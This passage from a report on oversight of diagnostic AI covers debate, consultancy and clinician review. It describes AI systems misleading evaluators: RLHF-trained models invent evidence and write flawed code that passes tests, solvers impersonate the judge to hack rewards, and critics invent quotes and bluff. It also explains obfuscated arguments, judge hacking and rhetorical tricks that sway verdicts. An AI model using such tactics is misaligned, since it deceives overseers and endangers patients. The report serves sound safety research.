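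In a further test, a simulated clinician argued directly with the model. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. A good judge would change its mind often when it was wrong and rarely when it was right.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Difference in points |
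|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 20 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 changed their answers in response to almost any argument, while Qwen3 80B Thinking changed its answers in response to hardly any. None of the three distinguished much between right and wrong arguments. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 much harder both to mislead and to correct. The difference between the two columns is only a rough measure of judgement, because they cover different cases, and the cases a model got wrong at first were probably harder.

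GPT-4o judged both medical debates, each between two agents who could challenge each other and were not clinicians. The 97% figure therefore doesn't predict how often GPT-4o would accept a false argument in a debate, but it does suggest that GPT-4o would be a poor judge of consultancy.

When the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, the effect differed between models. GPT-5, run without extra reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the clinician only asserted the wrong one, and 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 73.9% of the time without reasons and 42.9% with them. A developer can't assume that a judge that handles one kind of argument well will handle another kind well, or that a newer model will behave like its predecessor.

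Lopez and colleagues tested a simple precaution, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. With this statement, the three models they tested it on again listed the correct diagnosis about as often as they did when working alone, and they still benefited from expert advice. For models that give way easily, Lopez and colleagues also recommend asking for the model's own diagnosis before showing it the clinician's. Xu and colleagues' skin study gives a similar reason for asking people to answer first.

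### When the judge makes the same mistake

Even a judge that resists persuasion will approve a false step if it has learned the same false rule as the AI. Language models learn from much of the same public text, including medical websites, textbooks and exam questions. If the claim that a normal scan rules out a bleed appears in many of these sources, and the six-hour limit in only a few, both the AI and its judge may learn the simpler rule, and the judge may then approve the error even if the AI makes no attempt to deceive it.

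Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of medical questions. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the AI it supervises, it would know the right answer to about 95% of the questions the AI got wrong, and could catch those errors. But if it shared 60% of the AI's mistakes, it could use its own knowledge to catch at most about 40% of them. Its overall accuracy could be the same in both cases, so testing its general medical knowledge would not show whether it shares the AI's mistakes.

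Rouillard and colleagues' results can be used to measure this kind of overlap among the three models in their jury. The models' error rates imply a total of about 95 dangerous diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.1 made severe errors on five of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven and o3 on three. These 15 errors involved only eight diagnoses, and at least two models erred on five of them. If the models had erred independently, the expected number of such overlaps would have been less than one.

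By the same counts, when one model missed a danger, each of the other two missed it about 60% of the time, compared with about 5% across all the dangerous diagnoses. Combining the models therefore did little to prevent severe errors. The jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for o3 alone. Combining votes also did little to prevent errors when people with a shared misconception voted on a debate.

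Shared training data is only one possible reason for the overlap, since the three models also lacked the same information. In one disputed case, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis risky partly because of the patient's age, which the models had not received. In another, the specialists mistakenly marked down a diagnosis for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included. With only eight diagnoses, a few cases like these could account for much of the overlap. The figures also compare judges only with each other, not with the systems they supervise.

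Asking one model the same question many times is even less likely to remove a shared mistake. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, the share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions that they repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3% as a result. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6%, because it made those mistakes consistently.

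Different reference sources may not be enough either. The system that Maiga and colleagues built was least accurate on pregnancy and obstetric cases, at 71.4%. Pregnancy changes the normal range for vital signs, and the model mistook findings that are normal in pregnancy for signs of a problem. The system's two agents consulted different websites, but they and the judge were all GPT-4o, so if one agent misread such a finding, the other agent and the judge were likely to misread it too.

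## How a wrong argument wins

The argument for sending the headache patient home includes the false claim that a normal scan rules out a bleed. An AI could make almost the same case using only true statements about her history of migraine, her symptoms and the normal scan. Someone who compared each statement with the record would find no mistake, because the argument's only flaw would be that it omits the time of the scan.

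### Selective truth

This kind of argument works because listeners tend to treat the findings they hear as typical of all the findings in the record. Suppose the record contains 20 independent findings. Each has a 70% chance of favouring migraine if the patient has migraine, and a 40% chance if she has a bleed. If someone draws four findings at random and all four favour migraine, the odds of migraine rise by a factor of (0.7 ÷ 0.4)⁴, or about nine. But an advocate who chooses the findings can find four that favour migraine about 98% of the time even if the patient has a bleed. Hearing those four should raise the odds of migraine by a factor of only about 1.02.

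The judge therefore needs to know how the speaker chose the findings, and asking the AI what to look up may not be enough. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people went online to check a model's answers on subjects that included surgery. Half also received questions that the model had written to help them check. The questions did not help them overall, even though nobody had told the model to hide anything.

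In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing time, but the judge still has to see why it matters. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in the story debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Model judges also miss good arguments. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Eleven of the mistakes came from the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winning argument.

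### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes the honest debater can't find the flaw either. In the prime-counting example, the opponent could always tell which half of the range had the wrong count. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a situation in which the opponent can't tell where the error is. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. Both debaters may know that one of the answers is wrong, but the honest one can't work out which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose in the earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

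An obfuscated version of the headache argument might replace step 4 with a long calculation. The calculation would start from the sensitivity of CT and make 30 adjustments for factors such as the patient's age, the scanner model and the radiologist's experience, each with a figure from a different paper. The result is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a bleed. The opponent thinks this is far too low, because the British study found about 0.3% for patients scanned at 12–18 hours. But the rules require her to choose one adjustment to dispute. If one of the 30 is wrong and she can only guess which, she will usually challenge a sound one and lose.

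*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a theoretical paper from 2019, describes a related tactic from games such as Go, where a losing player may complicate the position to make the outcome less predictable. A debater with a weak case could do the same.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that together support it.
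2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, which the prover breaks down in turn, until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator can give each of the 30 adjustments a 98% chance of being right without knowing which one is wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. So an argument that nobody can check loses, though it could win under the older protocol.

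Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. The proof assumes that the human judge answers the simplest claims correctly and that the debaters play close to their best. An honest prover can also win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The calculation with 30 adjustments is unstable because raising each adjustment's chance of being right from 98% to 99.5% would raise the chance that all are right from 55% to 86%. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

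In the headache case, there is a stable argument for considering a lumbar puncture, because NICE's six-hour rule applies whether the chance of a bleed is 0.3% or 3%. But many diagnoses depend on adding up weak evidence from a dozen findings, and the protocol would reject some correct ones. A hospital could tolerate that if a doctor reviewed each rejected diagnosis. The requirement for a reliable human judge is harder to meet with lay people, because the debate might end on a claim such as "blood becomes harder to see on a scan as hours pass", which the patient's brother can't settle by looking at the record.

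In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with this protocol, using questions about long stories. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that are best in theory and those that training finds. They say scale isn't the only problem, but both debaters began as a model with only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what a capable medical AI would learn.

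### Errors that a debater can predict

A judge's systematic mistakes are easier to exploit than her random ones because they are predictable. Suppose a lay judge favours the more common diagnosis whenever she is unsure. She will usually be right about sudden headaches, since most people who have one do not have a haemorrhage, and her overall accuracy may look good. But when a patient does have a haemorrhage, a dishonest debater only has to create doubt and then propose migraine. The bias therefore does most harm to the few patients with a haemorrhage, who most need someone to check the diagnosis.

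The 2019 paper also warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, much as a hacker finds one in software. This is now usually called judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse juries as a possible defence. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge should be assessed on the claims that a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, rather than on her average accuracy.

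Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of simple medical claims, and a debater who knows the judge's weaknesses has 50 ways to break up an argument, each ending on a different claim. The chance that the judge gets at least one of those 50 claims wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

If three judges make unrelated errors, the debater has to find a claim that fools two of them. The chance of this is about 0.12% per claim, or about 6% across all 50. If the judges share the same errors, the chance across all 50 is 64% again. Three people with no medical training would probably all believe that a normal scan rules out a bleed, so the members of a diverse jury would need to differ in what they know, not just in age or background. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, voting did little to help groups in which most members shared a false belief.

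A debate can even strengthen such a belief. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general view of each topic. The model chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before reading the debates and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These beliefs were artificial, and the models may have been answering in character. But people have false intuitions too. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition in 29% of the cases where the verdict was wrong.

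### Rhetoric with the facts held constant

How an argument sounds can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

- anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first;
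- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- a preference for technical language;
- a preference for longer arguments.

In the headache case, a debater could open with the patient's long history of migraine. He could then argue that she must have either a migraine or a bleed severe enough to make her drowsy, which is a false choice because some patients with a bleed are alert. He could also replace "the scan looked normal" with "neuroimaging demonstrated no radiological evidence of haemorrhage", which sounds more conclusive but adds no information.

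Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit, with a small bonus for choosing correctly. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. A side did about 17 points better when it used the tricks than when its opponent did, and the 8.6 figure is half that difference. If an honest debater would normally win 60% of the time, she might win about 51% against an opponent who used these tricks, and about 69% if she used them herself.

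The estimates for the individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks selected because they seemed to work, rather than from ordinary rhetoric. This makes the experiment a reasonable stand-in for an AI that has learned what persuades its judges. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate.

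The study's title overstates its results. The study shows that rhetoric can change verdicts, but not that it helps liars more than honest debaters. It didn't include a debate in which both sides used the rhetorical tricks. If both did, the effects might partly cancel out, but in consultancy there is no second side to offset them.

### Training on a non-expert's approval

Developers can unintentionally train a model to make persuasive wrong arguments, because training on human approval rewards seeming right as well as being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first controlled demonstration of this with human evaluators and an ordinary training method. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to increase an automatic score that imitates human approval.

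Their first task used the same collection of reading questions as the debate experiments. A model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

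The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward imitated the decisions of judges in Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the other imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, the reward imitated evaluators who run only a couple of simple tests. In each case, evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
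|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges from the debate study | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than guessing.

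The reading model learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and build consistent arguments on subtle causal errors. The programming model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for.

Programming is the closer parallel to diagnosis. Raters might know to look for only three things in advice about a headache: a mention of the scan, a mention of the neurological examination and instructions on when to come back. A model trained on their approval would learn to include all three. Training would not encourage it to learn the six-hour rule, because the raters would never reward it for knowing the rule.

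Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did no better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

Both models were small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters, and more time would probably have helped the evaluators. But patients and paid raters are often in a hurry too. The evaluators also had some advantages over a lay judge in medicine, since they could understand every line of the passage and the students knew how to program. The experiment therefore shows how training a model can affect evaluators who lack time. The effect could be larger on people who also lack the relevant knowledge, but nobody has measured it for diagnoses.

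Model judges without an answer key have a similar weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that when a model is shown an answer, its verdict does not reliably show whether the answer is correct, so training against such verdicts can reward persuasion.

Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

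### Does skill at arguing favour the truth?

Several experiments have found that judges become more accurate when debaters get better at winning, so persuasive skill does not always favor wrong answers. In the hidden-story debates run by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael report that training a model to win debates against copies of itself made judges more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judges' accuracy.

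This is probably because refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues argued about debate in general. A more skilled opponent would point out the time of the scan sooner and more clearly, but more skill wouldn't give the AI defending the scan a better answer. The opponent's advantage depends on whether the judge can recognise good evidence, and longer training gives the debaters more chances to find out when she can't.

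*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard mathematics problems. RLAIF works like RLHF, except that an AI judge gives the reward. In the baseline, a Gemini model wrote a solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers to measure what was happening, but not for training.

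The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed about the same. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held steady after the peak with debate but declined without it. A developer who trains a medical model on lay approval has no answer key for detecting when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't have to be stopped at the right moment would be valuable.

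However, the critic needed a strict word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge's flaws. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

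The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. A medical critic trained this way might object to every decision to send a patient home, and the brother would have to work out which objections were serious.

In a similar 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues found that the critic won by making spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment still became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse. This is possible because a right solution may still earn a higher reward than a wrong one even if the judge rejects more of each. A developer who only wants a better model might accept this outcome, but it would be no use to a patient who relies on the judge's verdict about her diagnosis.

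Differences between the two experiments could explain their results. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how much it could reason before answering. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The second experiment is more encouraging for debate, but debate's advantage in peak accuracy was only about two points. The statistical analysis also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

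Two other changes made matters worse, though they might seem helpful to lay judges. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as developers often do with paid raters, led to faster hacking than showing one solution at a time. Asking the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and sped up the decline that followed.

A lay judge in medicine is probably more like the weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues tested next than the standard judge, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The weakened judge had to answer in fewer than 50 words, without reasoning first. It was easily swayed, and the critic learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge, though the replies also contained accusations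 and words in all capitals. Software that verifies quotations, as used in the hidden-story debates, would catch the invented ones.

Mathematics also has clear right answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect in fields without them. Their judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Under the same rule, an AI that diagnosed the headache patient with migraine would probably be rewarded, and training would reinforce the false claim about the scan along with the diagnosis.

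## Which parts of a diagnosis can be made checkable, and when a clinician must decide

The patient's brother can settle some of the claims about the 14-hour scan by reading, but he would need years of training to settle others. A safe arrangement would have him check what he can and send the rest to a doctor.

### Sorting the headache diagnosis

| Question | Where the answer is | Can the brother settle it? |
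|---|---|---|
| Does she have a history of migraine? | The record | Yes |
| When did the headache begin, and when was the scan? | The record | Yes |
| How many hours apart were they? | Arithmetic | Yes |
| What does NICE advise after a normal scan at that point? | The guideline | Yes, if he has the right page |
| Did the pain peak within minutes? | The patient's memory | Yes, by asking her |
| Does the scan really show no blood? | The images | No |
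| How much does a normal scan at 14 hours lower her risk? | Studies and clinical judgement | No |
| Is a dangerous condition missing from the list? | Medical knowledge | No |

The brother needs only the two times, the subtraction and the guideline to find the problem in step 4. In the AI's reasoning, the scan rules out a bleed, but NICE advises clinicians to consider another test. He can notice this conflict without knowing why blood becomes harder to see.

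However, somebody has to give him the questions. A doctor could write one list for all sudden headaches, much as doctors write rubrics for model judges.

No such list is complete. A clot in the veins that drain the brain can also start with a sudden headache, and a plain CT scan can look normal. This condition appears in neither the AI's argument nor the objection to it, so the brother could confirm every statement in front of him and still miss it.

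### What each safeguard adds to the catch rate

Users can record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, people tended to defer more when they saw the AI's answer first. Zewe reported a suggestion, based on that study, to have users state a hypothesis and then have the AI point out other conditions to consider. The study doesn't give a catch rate for this arrangement, but it suggests a ceiling. If lay participants who saw written reasons had kept their first answers, they would have caught about 21 percentage points more of the AI's errors, but they would also have lost a gain of about 13 points on the images the AI got right.

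A first answer may be more useful for sending cases to a clinician whenever it differs from the AI's. This misses cases where both make the same mistake. If the brother already thinks his sister has a migraine and the AI wrongly says so too, its answer will confirm his belief.

Software can confirm that a quotation matches its source, as it did in the debates about a story the judge couldn't read. That would expose an AI that invented a line from NICE, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, NICE does advise against a routine lumbar puncture, but that advice applies to scans done within six hours of the first symptoms. The brother would need to see the six-hour limit next to the time of his sister's scan.

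The best medical evidence on citations is discouraging, because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted far fewer wrong answers when a citation seemed to support the answer. As of early October 2026, there was no known trial of software-verified citations with lay judges of diagnoses.

**A second AI that looks for errors.** In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code and puzzles, adding a critic lowered the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the pairs of models that benefited. This is only a rough guide to how much a critic would help a lay person.

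*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a useful objection that the judge could check. A program had to build a branching diagram of a requested size and refuse impossible requests. The judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. A critic then supplied an impossible request, for a total of three when the smallest possible total was five. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program.

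In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection after drawing up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't contain. Because a correct objection doesn't help a judge who doesn't check it, a medical critic should have to give an objection that the brother can settle by looking.

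Step 4 can be split into five small questions about the radiologist's report, the time of onset, the time of the scan, the hours between them and the guideline. None of the studies covered so far has tested splitting a step this way with lay judges of diagnoses. If the brother answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and his mistakes are independent, he gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The source of the questions also matters, because questions written by the model itself didn't help participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment.

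Splitting the argument does let judges assess the reasoning separately from the diagnosis. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers to mathematics problems through steps that made no sense, so judges couldn't supervise the reasoning through a debate about the final answer. The headache argument has the same problem. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading each step against a rubric.

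The benefit of using several judges depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose three judges each catch half of the AI's errors, wrongly reject one right answer in six, and err independently. A majority vote still catches half of the errors, but it cuts wrong rejections from 16.7% to 7.4% of right answers. If any one judge can reject an answer, the three catch 87.5% of errors (1 − 0.5³), but they also reject 42% of right answers. Neither rule helps much when the judges share a misconception, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

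### Sending doubtful cases to a clinician

A rule that refers doubtful cases combines a lay judge's ability to notice trouble with a clinician's ability to resolve it. Four rates determine how well it works:

- e is the AI's error rate;
- c is the share of wrong answers that the lay judge refers, which is her catch rate;
- f is the share of right answers that she refers;
- k is the share of the referred errors that the clinician catches.

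The referral rate is ec + (1 − e)f, and the error rate after review is e(1 − ck). Clinician time is the number of referrals multiplied by the minutes per referral.

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes a clinician spends ten minutes on each case and catches 90% of the errors in the cases she reviews. The single judge's rates are roughly those of the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study, who caught half the errors and rejected about one in six right answers. The lay readers' rates come from Shekar and colleagues' study, where people rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones.

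| What the clinician sees | Cases referred | Errors caught | Errors left | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cases that lay readers doubt | 58 | 12 | 88 | 10 |
| A random fifth of cases | 200 | 18 | 82 | 33 |
| Cases that one judge doubts | 200 | 45 | 55 | 33 |
| Cases that most of three judges doubt | 117 | 45 | 55 | 19 |
| Cases that any of three judges doubts | 467 | 79 | 21 | 78 |
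| Everything | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 167 |

Reviewing a single judge's referrals takes clinicians 33 hours, the same as reviewing a random sample, but catches two and a half times as many errors. So even a judge with a mediocre catch rate can be valuable if she only has to decide which cases a clinician should see. Each of her false alarms takes up ten minutes of a clinician's time and doesn't leave a patient without treatment.

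The judge also misses half of the errors, so 50 would remain even if the clinician caught every error referred to her. Assuming that the clinician catches 90% of the errors she sees is generous. If she caught only half of them, as the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study did, reviewing one judge's referrals would leave 75 errors, and reviewing everything would leave 50.

When the AI is more accurate, the clinician spends more time for each error caught. If the AI's error rate is 2%, the single judge refers 173 cases, and the AI is wrong in only ten of them. The clinician spends 29 hours to catch nine errors, or more than three hours for each.

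Referring cases based on the judge's confidence can send most of them to the clinician. With the 85% confidence threshold from Carro and colleagues' debates, the clinician would see 724 of 1,000 cases, which would take 121 hours.

Referring cases by type doesn't depend on anyone having doubts, so it covers the situation in which the brother sees nothing wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases involve symptoms such as a sudden severe headache, and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. The single judge would already refer 15 of the 50, including ten of the errors. Sending the clinician the other 35 would take about six more hours and catch nine more errors. These numbers are invented, and a real rule would need data on which types of case the AI most often gets wrong.

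The AI could also flag its own weak answers. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. He wants it to help patients prepare a list of uncertainties and questions for their appointment. This would help the headache patient if the AI could identify its claim about the scan as uncertain.

### A physician who approves every diagnosis

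Google tested an arrangement in which an AI interviews the patient but a physician decides what to tell her. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the system, called g-AMIE, which works as follows:

1. The AI asks the patient about her symptoms and history by text. A second AI component checks every reply and removes any individual medical advice.
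2. The AI summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct it.
3. It writes a structured note with the findings, a differential diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note, with the full conversation beside it, and edits whatever she wants to change. She then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The patient only confirms her own account, which is one of the checks in the first table that a lay person can do well. Someone with medical training weighs the evidence.

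The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the AI's job under the same restrictions. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent physicians then graded the results.

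| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages the reviewer approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The AI did well, but graders detected little benefit from the physicians' review. The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, graders thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. The first diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 scenarios, but reviewers held back only four messages. They therefore let through at least seven messages in those scenarios, though some may still have recommended the right next steps.

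The reviewers were better at correcting factual errors. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, a rate similar to the human groups'. One note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and listed its absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such errors. They had the conversation next to the note, so they could find the errors by comparing the two.

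These results may underestimate what physicians can do. The reviewers had no special training for the task and couldn't contact the patient themselves. The graders may also have disagreed with the reviewers about style, or assumed a different kind of clinic. When the first draft is very good, even random changes tend to make it worse. On the other hand, every author worked for Google's parent company, the patients were actors, and a language model scored the diagnoses for accuracy.

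Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But if a physician has to review every case, the number of physicians still limits how many patients can be seen.

### Real patients, and the transcript nobody read

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a later version of AMIE talked to real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. A physician watched each of 100 conversations live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk. The patients then saw their usual clinic's staff within five days. Triage staff had already screened out emergencies, so a patient with a sudden severe headache should have been excluded from the study.

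The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3% (95% confidence). They did interject three times. Once, they corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was still in the future, which the patient could have done. The other two interjections, a question about symptoms of a possible emergency and an explanation of when to seek emergency care, required medical knowledge.

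The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards received the conversation and a summary before the visit. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they hadn't had a chance to look at either. If 27% of reviewers don't open the file, the clinician's catch rate k in the formula falls by the same proportion, from 90% to 66%.

### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing whether physician review can be reduced over time. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Its task is easier than the headache case because it doesn't diagnose new illnesses, but the pilot is one of the clearest examples of a plan to phase out physician review.

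In the first phase of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Sources differ on when this full review ends and what follows it. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the threshold at 250 patients, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 250 renewals in each category of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will then check 10% of cases, but Healthesystems describes a second phase in which physicians review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the fact.

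About seven months into the pilot, it was still in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and 91% agreement doesn't show whether they checked the AI's decisions or deferred to them. Only cases with known errors could show that. The state has begun an independent review. In response to the "overly cautious" verdicts, the company said it could adjust the system to approve more requests. This would reduce false alarms, but the AI might also refer fewer of the cases that need a physician.

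If physicians reviewed 250 cases and found no serious errors, that would still be weak evidence for removing the reviewer. The true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, or 2.4% if the physicians noticed only half of them. A Doctronic founder told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would contain 240 serious errors. Checking one case in ten afterwards would help estimate the error rate but leave at least 90% of the errors undetected.

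In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That defence won't apply in the later phases. Drug Topics (2026) quoted an expert who said the AI would then decide independently, with a Doctronic physician still listed as the prescriber.

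Utah has also considered whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, May 2026). A reviewer who sees only what the patient told the AI can't notice a kidney problem the patient forgot to mention.

### The American test of independent review

American law uses a professional's ability to check a recommendation to decide whether some software counts as a medical device. If it does, it falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January:

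1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test reports and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

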